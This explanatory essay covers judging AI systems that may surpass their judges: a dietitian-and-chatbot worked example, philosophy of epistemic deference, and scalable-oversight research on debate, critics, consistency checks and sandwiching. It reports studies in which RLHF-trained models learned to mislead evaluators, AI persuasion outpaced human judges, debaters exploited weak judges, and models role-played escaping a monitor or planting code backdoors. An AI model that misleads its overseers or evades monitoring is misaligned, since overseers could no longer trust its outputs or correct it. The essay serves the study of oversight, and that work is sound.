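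The gap between score and accuracy does the most harm if the developer trains the system on the dietitian's approval. Correcting all 50 of the system's errors would add three points to its score, while copying the 190 of her mistakes that it doesn't already make would add 19. Even a system that gave all her right answers and only half her wrong ones would score 90%, ten points more than a perfectly accurate system. A system can only learn mistakes that follow a pattern, so it won't learn her random slips. But if she wrongly believes that honey is harmless for diabetics, it can easily learn to give the same answer.

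The system and the dietitian disagree on 230 questions, and the system is right on 190 of them, or about 83%. Her rejection of an answer is therefore weak evidence against it, raising the chance that it is wrong from 5% to 17%.

A panel does better. By Condorcet's theorem, the majority of five such judges with independent errors is right about 94% of the time. When that majority rejects an answer, the system is still right about 54% of the time, so choosing between them is close to a coin toss. But the size of the majority matters a lot. After a three-to-two vote against it, the system is right 83% of the time, because the two approvals cancel two of the rejections. After a four-to-one vote it is right 23% of the time, and after a unanimous one about 2%.

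This only works if the judges' errors are independent. If all five judges repeat the same source half the time, and that source is also right 80% of the time, the system is still right in 77% of the cases where they unanimously reject its answer. Kohli's real panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent ones.

### Whether a judge's standing can test a better system

These numbers suggest a general argument against using anyone's authority as the standard for testing such a system. The dietitian's standing was a reason to side with her only while she was more likely to be right than the chatbot. Once that changes, a test can no longer justify counting every disagreement as the chatbot's error. Hiring a more senior dietitian only postpones the problem until the chatbot surpasses her too.

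Nobody can tell from the score alone that this has happened. Unless we assume that errors are independent, a score of 77% from a judge who is right 80% of the time is compatible with any accuracy from 57% to 97%. The system's accuracy is 57% if it shares all 200 of the dietitian's mistakes and adds 230 of its own, and 97% if it avoids all of hers and makes only 30.

The argument is a sound objection to such scores, but it doesn't show that a weaker judge is useless. The dietitian's 230 rejections contain 40 of the system's 50 errors, and the answers she approved are right 98.7% of the time. If the developer can do a thorough literature search for 230 answers but not for 1,000, she should check the ones the dietitian rejected. This works even if the dietitian knows less than the system, as long as she rejects wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. The developer then needs something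 other than the dietitian's judgment to settle the rejected cases.

A weaker judge may also have evidence that the system lacks. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 questions depend on something the patient told the dietitian but never typed. The system might be right on 99% of the other 900 and only 59% of these 100, which still averages 95%. If the dietitian is right 80% of the time on both groups, she is right in about 74% of her disagreements with the system on the 100 questions, but only 4% of those on the rest. A developer who knows which questions depend on such evidence can trust the dietitian on those and the system on the others.

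Checking an answer can also be easier than producing it when the system shows its work. A bare "yes" or "no" offers no such advantage, because judging it is the same task as answering the question. Andrew Wiles spent seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem before he presented a proof in 1993, and a reviewer then found a serious flaw in it, according to Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*. The reviewer didn't need to be able to find the proof himself to see that a step failed. Similarly, a proof checker such as Lean can test every step of a proof that it could never have found.

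The argument doesn't apply to these checks because they don't rely on the reviewer's standing. The reviewer could point to the flawed step, and others could look at it. But if he finds no flaw, others have only his word that there is none, which is again only as reliable as his ability to find flaws.

### Whether the judge should defer

If the system is right in 83% of disagreements, perhaps the dietitian should adopt its answers. In her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski defended a strong form of deference to human authorities, building on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) explains and attacks this view. Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief gives a person a "pre-emptive" reason, which replaces her own reasons instead of being added to them. She still has her old reasons but no longer weighs them.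 For example, a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing the law against her hurry.

Raz's main argument is that someone who weighs an authority's view against her own will sometimes overrule it, and when she does, she errs at her own rate, which is higher than the authority's. Suppose the dietitian is right 80% of the time on her own and the system is right 95% of the time. If she always adopts the system's answer, she is also right 95% of the time. If she overrules it in half of their disagreements, and picks which ones no better than chance would, she falls to 87.5%.

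Zagzebski also cites experiments in which subjects predicted whether a light would flash red or green. It flashed green 75% of the time. Rats always chose green, so they were right 75% of the time. People chose green about 75% of the time, which would make them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

Lackey replies that both policies do worse than following the authority except when you are certain that it is wrong. The dietitian is right in only 17% of her 230 disagreements with the system. But suppose she is certain in 12 of them and right in ten of those 12. Overruling the system in just those 12 cases raises the number of right answers from 950 to 958. The policy helps if she is right more than half the time when she disagrees with the system and is certain, and the developer can measure this on questions with known answers.

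Lackey also points out that the dietitian could always follow the system without discarding her own reasons, by treating its answer as evidence strong enough to outweigh them. This is better than pre-emption because her own view should still affect her confidence. The system's answer is 98.7% likely to be right when she independently agrees and 83% likely when she doesn't. If she ignored her own view, she would have to say 95% both times, which would worsen her average Brier score from 0.043 to 0.0475. Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, similarly argues that pre-emption gives especially bad results when a person and an authority already agree.

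Another objection is that pre-emption can make it rational for cult members to believe whatever their leaders say, if they sincerely judge those leaders trustworthy by standards the leaders taught them. Zagzebski answers that an outrageous claim can destroy someone's trust in an authority, as when a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey asks how the claim could seem outrageous to a person who has set aside all her other evidence. Hexsel defends a narrower version of pre-emption that allows disagreement in a limited range of cases, and he argues that it doesn't leave people at the mercy of predatory authorities. Exceptions for outrageous claims offer little protection against a good AI system's mistakes, though, because most of them won't look outrageous.

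Whether the dietitian should defer to the system also depends on her task. When she advises a patient, she wants the right answer, so she should usually follow the system unless she has relevant information it lacks. When she evaluates the system, the developer wants to find out how often it is wrong. If she adopts its answers, she will score it at 100% however many it gets wrong. She should therefore write down her own answer before she sees the system's, even if she would then tell a patient to follow the system.

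### AI as an epistemic authority

Zagzebski and Lackey were writing about people, and philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority of the same kind. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that it can't, however accurate it is, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. On this view, a person who has learned to use a system well can form a "hybrid" with it, and the hybrid can be an expert and an authority.

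In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend the comparison between AI and human experts against a recent critic. They say the comparison was meant only to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also suggest that AI may be both a scientific instrument and an expert, two categories that people usually keep apart.

People trust thermometers, which understand nothing, so a system's lack of understanding doesn't by itself rule out trusting it. But a thermometer has one narrow job, and people know when it works. McMyler writes in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power* that Zagzebski starts with cases in which a person trusts someone else's way of forming beliefs more than her own. Most judges have little idea how a language model reaches its answers, so they have to rely on how often it has been right.

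Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems could be authorities but thinks pre-emption is even riskier with them than with people. A system that is usually right can seem infallible, and users may assume that it has already considered everything they know. It also shows no hesitation that might warn them of a mistake. Lange instead wants users to treat its output as one reason among others. They should withhold deference if

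- the question is outside the domain in which people have validated the system,
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors,
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or
- they have independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, they should defer.

In practice, Lange's rule is closer to pre-emption than it sounds. If the dietitian rejects the system's answer without offering a new reason, she meets none of the four conditions, since she is less reliable than the system. She must then defer under the rule, and her disagreement counts for nothing, though it should have lowered her confidence from 95% to 83%. The rule is more useful as a list of things for her to look for, especially evidence that the system never had. Lange also argues that human experts will lose their skills if they stop using them. That is a serious risk for anyone who depends on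 human judges, because a dietitian who has deferred for years may no longer be right 80% of the time.

He concludes that few current systems meet the requirements. Narrow medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical tests are among those that come closest. General-purpose chatbots are much harder to validate because people ask them about nearly everything. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) treats this problem as pressing because people increasingly get both information and specialised advice from language models.

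### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Lange's condition about validated domains raises a difficulty for the worked example, which assumed that the system is right 95% of the time. In practice, that figure would have to come from questions with known answers. But the developer wants to rely on it for questions nobody can check, since she doesn't need the system's authority when the answer is already known.

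Checkable questions tend to be narrow and well studied, with short answers, so they aren't representative of all questions. A laboratory can measure whether a drug raises blood potassium, but nobody can check whether a given diet is the best one for a particular man over the next 20 years. Developers can also train a system on checkable questions by rewarding right answers. On other questions, they can usually reward only answers that somebody approves of, which may teach the system something other than how to answer correctly.

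People have some idea of which skills go together in a human expert. A dietitian who calculates carbohydrates correctly has probably also learned which diets are dangerous, because the same course taught both. That inference is less safe with AI. First Proof's referees, for example, read proofs that were meticulous in the routine parts but vague at the hardest step.

Suppose the system's accuracy drops to 70% on the uncheckable questions while the dietitian's stays at 80%. She would then be right in 63% of their disagreements, and deferring to the system would be a mistake. The developer would see their rate of agreement fall from 77% to 62%. But agreement would also fall to 62% if the system were still right 95% of the time and the dietitian's accuracy had dropped to 63%. In that case, the system would be right in 92% of their disagreements, and the developer should defer to it. The developer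 can't tell from the agreement rate which of these has happened, and so can't tell whether to defer to the system.

Goldman notes that some claims become checkable later, which offers a partial remedy. The developer can store the system's answers to currently open questions and score them once those questions are settled. This gives better evidence than a test on old questions, because nobody could have trained the system on the correct answers. But the questions that get settled may be easier than those that never are, and some questions have no prospect of being settled. Lackey cites Sarah McGrath's point that we have no independent check on who the moral experts are. A system's record in pharmacology gives very little reason to defer to it about how much risk a patient should accept for the sake of a pleasant diet.

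### Judges can be swayed

Lackey wants people to treat experts as advisers whose reasons they weigh, rather than as authorities to defer to. She argues that even someone who can't tell which of two experts is more reliable can tell which one explains things more clearly, listens better and is more open-minded. These are sensible criteria for choosing a hospital ethics consultant, but a language model can explain clearly and respond patiently to every objection while being wrong.

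The mathematician Terence Tao makes a similar point about proofs. He told Live Science that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, so readers could often spot bad work by its style. "But AI has broken that signal," he said. Tao thinks AI is much better at sounding right than at being right. The article was about mathematicians' encounters with a 2025 model, and newer models are much better at mathematics. Even so, readers can't use style to find a system's wrong proofs if all its proofs are equally polished.

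Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much tone affects judges. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or uncertain. Crowd workers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the text was assertive. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the hesitant texts than in the ordinary ones, but the crowd workers found more in the hesitant texts.

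Other crowd workers scored the same outputs for overall quality, and their scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the text seemed. Good answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation alone doesn't prove bias. The comparison with the researchers' own marks is better evidence, though it assumes those marks are correct. A developer who trains a chatbot on such scores could make it sound more confident without making it more accurate.

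The models in that experiment are now old, and current ones are far more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Some of the human persuaders were elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

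The AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed. It seems to have won by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation compared with about 12 under those limits. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

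These participants were not judging AI outputs for correctness, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them, so the results don't give an error rate for evaluators. But an evaluator who has to judge a long, confident answer is in a similar position, and may be no better at noticing which of 37 claims are false. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but evaluators usually give their verdicts immediately after reading, before the effect has had time to fade.

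A system can learn to persuade its judges without being told to if its training rewards their approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes the judges worse at judging. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards answers that people approve of.) They trained small language models on stand-ins for human approval, such as a program that predicts which answers people prefer.

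People then judged the models' outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice and argument. They then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For the programming task, ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it. The reading task appears twice in the table because the researchers trained one model on general preferences and another on judgments of this task.

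| | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised the evaluators' approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. In one case, the evaluators did worse than chance after training. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so they hadn't become lazier. But they were wrong on the reading task more than 40% of the time even before training. These were weak judges under time pressure, and a dietitian with an hour might judge more accurately.

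Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut the reading passages so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The program that assigned the rewards didn't receive the passage at all. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and learned to sound correct instead. When they restored the passages in one of the three set-ups and used a newer model, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, and they accept that training on approval can teach a model to mislead, noting that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

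The criticism greatly weakens the study as evidence about ordinary training. The evaluators' error rates still measure how well people judged outputs of this kind. The faulty set-up also resembles training under a judge who knows too little, because the rewards depended on whether an argument sounded good and not on whether it was true. The resemblance is imperfect because the model also lacked facts. Neither experiment paired a model that had the facts with a judge that lacked them.

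When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for answers that were actually correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. Developers can't give that reward on uncheckable questions, which is another reason not to assume that a system's track record on checkable questions carries over to them.

In the worked example, the dietitian's errors were assumed to be independent of the system's, but training the system on her approval can remove that independence. She originally approved 10 of the system's 50 wrong answers and caught the other 40. If the system became persuasive enough for her to approve 70% of its wrong answers, about the highest rate in the table, she would catch only 15. Its score would rise from 77% to 79.5%, although it would be no more accurate.

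## Helping less capable judges test a claim

A dietitian who knows less than the AI system can still catch its mistakes if someone shows her where to look. Researchers have developed several aids for this. Most work only when checking an answer is easier than producing one, which is often but not always the case.

Suppose a system defends a diet plan with an argument of 200 steps, one of which is false. A dietitian would recognise the false step if she read it, but she has time for only 20 steps. If she picks them at random, she has a 10% chance of finding the false one. If a critic tells her that the mistake is in step 137, she needn't trust the critic, because she can read that step and judge it herself.

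Random sampling also gets less useful as systems improve, because a better system makes fewer mistakes and a sample is less likely to include one. If five of the 200 steps were false, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them 41% of the time.

Checking a claim isn't always easier than coming up with it. The claim that a diet is safe with every diabetes drug is easy to refute, since one dangerous drug is enough, but confirming it means checking them all. Checking that a diet is the best one for a patient takes about as much knowledge as choosing it did. Pointing out a false step doesn't help if the dietitian reads it and still doesn't see that it is false.

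Language models seem to be better at checking answers than producing them, at least in programming and logic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested models that could solve 60–74% of such problems on their own and could tell whether a proposed answer was right 76–91% of the time.

### Two systems argue before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to argue against each other. Two systems take opposite sides of a question and make short statements in turn, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The winner gets the reward. Irving and colleagues hoped lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so the systems would learn to tell the truth.

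In the 200-step example, the judge could ask the critic which half of the argument contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. Eight questions narrow the 200 steps down to one.

Irving and colleagues make the general point with an analogy to complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are to solve. A judge with limited time who sees a single answer can settle only questions in the class NP, where a right answer has a proof short enough to check. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger. One such question is whether White can force a win in a certain kind of board game. Nobody could write out every line of play, but one debater can choose White's best moves and the other Black's best replies, so the judge only has to look at the final position.

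Real debaters don't play perfectly, so debate has to be tested in experiments. In the first, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels. But *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) cites earlier experiments in which debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer questions about a long passage.

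Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked whether each quotation was genuine. For comparison, other judges heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

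Two newer studies tested whether debate can correct people who start with a wrong belief. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested 68 people on claims about COVID-19. Half of them held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known science and technology, such as mirror life, with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters. The table gives the percentage of right answers with and without help. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

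| Judges | Unaided → with a single adviser | Unaided → with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, hidden stories (Khan and colleagues) | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| AI judges, hidden stories (Khan and colleagues) | 48% → 54% | 48% → 76% |
| People, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| People, little-known science (Carro and colleagues) | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
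| Claude Sonnet 4, little-known science (Carro and colleagues) | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 79.0% |

Debate did better than a single adviser in every row, but the adviser is easy to beat because it argues for the wrong answer half the time. Rahman and colleagues found that when a judge initially had the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, the judge switched about half the time.

A chatbot would normally argue for the answer it favours. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) let an AI adviser do this, and AI judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. When a second AI had to argue against the answer the first had chosen, the judges were much better at noticing wrong answers but accepted right ones slightly less often.

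Kenton and colleagues ran a harder test on nine tasks, comparing debate with no help at all. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, debate helped, though giving the judge the article helped more. When nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. This suggests that much of the improvement in Khan's study probably came from the genuine quotations, which gave judges evidence they didn't have. A developer who wants to use debate should therefore ensure the debaters cite studies her dietitians can look up.

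The human result in Carro's study also needs caution. The readers' score rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement, but they started below chance because the researchers had made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 92 people, which is small enough that a final score of 57.6% could be the result of guessing. The debate usefully moved people away from a false belief but didn't make them reliable judges.

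Majority votes of several people who had read the same debate were somewhat more accurate, at 62.5%, and letting judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy. The effect of debate varied a lot among AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

### One critic instead of two debaters

A judge may not need a full debate. Elasky and colleagues had one model propose a solution and argue for it, while a second copy of the model acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged the solution. In three of five pairings, the judge did clearly better with the critic than with the proposer alone. It approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often. Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals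 made no measurable difference.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge also did less checking. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one, because it deferred to the critic. Both problems occurred in the same two pairings, so the study can't show which matters more, but a developer can test for both before relying on a critic.

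Model-written criticisms also help people find faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people found something to criticise in 54% of a model's answers on their own and in 78% when they could see such criticisms. Most of the extra criticisms people made were minor, and the increase doesn't show that they were all justified.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to criticise computer code. These critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

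The number of false alarms matters because most outputs of a good system are sound. Suppose 10 of 100 chatbot replies contain a dangerous mistake. A critic reports eight of these mistakes, along with imaginary ones in 27 of the 90 sound replies. A dietitian reviewing the replies who believes every report rejects 27 good replies to catch eight bad ones. If she checks each report and recognizes two-thirds of the imaginary mistakes as false, she rejects only nine good replies. The critic is therefore most useful to a judge who can tell whether a reported mistake is real.

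Judges also need time to rule out faults that don't exist. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) describes a small experiment in which some programmers had help from GPT-4o mini, a fairly weak model. Those without the model did as well or better on most measures, partly because those with it spent time following its plausible but wrong suggestions.

### Answers that contradict each other

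Critics and debaters make claims of their own that somebody has to check. A consistency check avoids this by comparing the system's answers with one another, so it needs no answer key.

Suppose a system gives a 70% chance that a regulator will approve a drug by June and, in a separate conversation, a 45% chance that it won't. These add up to 115%, so at least one of them is wrong. We can even say by how much. If the system gives probabilities *p* and *q* for an event and its negation, and the right probability of the event is *t*, then

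|p − t| + |q − (1 − t)| ≥ |p + q − 1|

The two errors add up to at least 15 percentage points, so one of the answers is off by at least 7.5 points. This is similar to Corrada-Emmanuel's reasoning about judges who disagree, except that the conflicting answers come from the same system.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied checks of this kind in three areas. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would improve and then worsen over time, although a record can only improve. An AI system that decided on bail released one defendant only after the researchers had added a serious crime to his record. The chess example is the most encouraging for weak judges, because someone who plays far worse than the engine can see that the two evaluations conflict, even without being able to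 tell which is right.

The developer could ask her chatbot whether a diet is safe for a patient, then ask again about the same patient with kidney disease. If the answer changes from "no" to "yes", the chatbot has probably made a mistake. But this test assumes that kidney disease never makes a diet safer. Unlike the rules of chess or probability, that assumption needs a dietitian to confirm it.

Passing a consistency check proves very little, since a system, like a judge, can be consistently wrong. A system that gives every event a 50% chance passes the negation test perfectly, because its probabilities for an event and its negation always add up to 100%. Training systems to pass these checks could teach them to repeat the same mistake more consistently.

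### Testing an aid between non-experts and experts

Before the developer relies on a critic or a debate, she needs to know whether it helps people who know less than the system. Ajeya Cotra proposed a test for this in 2021, now known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the system is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts use the critic or debate to get the best answers they can, without help from the experts. Then the experts mark the results. If the non-experts do nearly as well as the experts, the critic or debate works on that task.

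In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a very simple aid. They let people chat with an unreliable AI assistant. These people did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they had without it. Khan's study has the same structure, except that its judges knew less only because they couldn't read the story.

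The method is sensible, but success in such a test may not carry over to questions that no human expert can answer. One reason is that researchers can create a gap in knowledge by hiding a text, and a quotation can then supply the missing fact. A future system may instead be better at reasoning than the judge, and reading more of an argument won't help a judge who can't follow it.

A sandwiching test also uses answers that experts have already found and accepted, so someone must have been able to understand the reasons for them. People may not be able to understand the reasons for what a much better system discovers. The models in these experiments had been trained to be honest, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive ones.

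The most serious difficulty is that nobody would notice if the aid stopped working. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people by definition struggle to evaluate the tasks for which they need such help. A developer who tests a critic on lay people can ask her dietitians to check the lay people's judgments. If the chatbot then overtakes the dietitians and she gives them the critic too, nobody is left who can check the dietitians' judgments.

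### A wider gap between judge and system

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly oversight fails as systems pull ahead. They had AI models play four games in which a "guard" tries to see through a usually stronger opponent:

- in Mafia, a group must find the one player who is secretly eliminating the others,
- in Debate, a judge must pick the right side,
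- in Backdoor Code, an inspector must spot a hidden fault that someone planted in a program, and
- in Wargames, a monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story.

The researchers rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player who is 400 points ahead is expected to win 91% of the time. Each model had a rating for general ability, based on visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena, and a separate rating for each role in each game. With these ratings, the researchers could fit lines showing how skill in each role rises with general ability.

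They then estimated the chance of successful oversight when the system is 400 points ahead in general ability. The guard can check a slightly stronger model, which then checks a stronger one, and so on up to the system. This shrinks the gap at each step, but every step has to succeed. If five steps each work 90% of the time, all five work only 59% of the time.

Even with the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 9.4% for Wargames and 51.7% for Debate. The rates generally fall further as the gap grows. A judge in Debate who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, while random players almost never win the other games. So although Elasky and colleagues cite Debate as the method with the highest success rate, the judge gets almost nothing from the debate at this gap.

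These percentages are rough because they come from extending fitted lines to cases that nobody tested, and because the models were only playing assigned roles. A more hopeful result is that in Debate, the judges got better as their general ability increased, while the debaters hardly became more convincing, so improving the judge may be worthwhile.

### When the more persuasive side is wrong

AI systems can out-argue champion debaters, so the more persuasive debater may win whichever side it is on. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories. Two AI debaters each accused a different suspect, one of whom was guilty. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches using one of four devices: repeating an early piece of information, adding length, using jargon, or arguing fallaciously. Then 369 people each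 read one debate and named a culprit. On average, the devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. No device had a statistically significant effect when tested separately.

This probably overstates the danger in an ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never had the chance to point out a fallacious argument, which is supposed to be the advantage of having an opponent.

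Khan's study offers some evidence that persuasiveness can help judges. When the researchers selected the most persuasive arguments on both sides, judges became more accurate, because the models improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. With a single adviser, the same selection made judges less accurate. Kenton and colleagues found a similar but weaker benefit from stronger debaters. However, Khan's judges could see which quotations were genuine. Without that protection, a debater could have made up a different story.

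All of these studies used existing models as debaters, but the original proposal was to train systems by debate. Carro and colleagues cite two attempts at such training from 2026. In one, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, models trained by debate were less likely to cheat for reward than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. It is too early to say which tendency will prevail.

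### Flaws that neither side can find

The example of the 200 steps assumed that the critic knows where the mistake is. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a case where it doesn't. A debater presents a long argument for a false conclusion, and every step looks plausible. The opponent may have good reason to believe that the conclusion is false but can't say which step is wrong, so asking which half contains the mistake is useless. Questioning the first debater may not help either, because that debater may not know where the mistake is.

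Suppose a debater's argument has 200 steps, each with an independent 99.5% chance of being right. Nobody has a good objection to any particular step, yet the chance that all of them are right is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the judge accepts every argument in which the opponent can't locate a flaw, a dishonest debater can win by making long, intricate arguments. If she rejects all long, intricate arguments, she also rejects the sound ones, and some true claims may have no short proof.

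One proposed remedy is cross-examination. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy hasn't seen what came later, so it can't adjust its answers to match. This can catch a debater that changes its story, but not one that doesn't know it is mistaken.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed another in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. One system breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to name the false one. In theory, an honest debater can then win without much more computation than its opponent. The guarantee holds only for stable arguments, roughly those where small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. The 200-step argument isn't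 stable in this sense, since lowering each step's chance of being right from 99.9% to 99.5% lowers the whole argument's chance from 82% to 37%.

Proof checkers avoid this problem in mathematics, but no such program exists for an argument about what a diabetic should eat. If dietitians can't find a flaw in a 200-step argument for a surprising diet, they should still ask for a shorter argument, or a prediction they can test, before recommending the diet to a patient.
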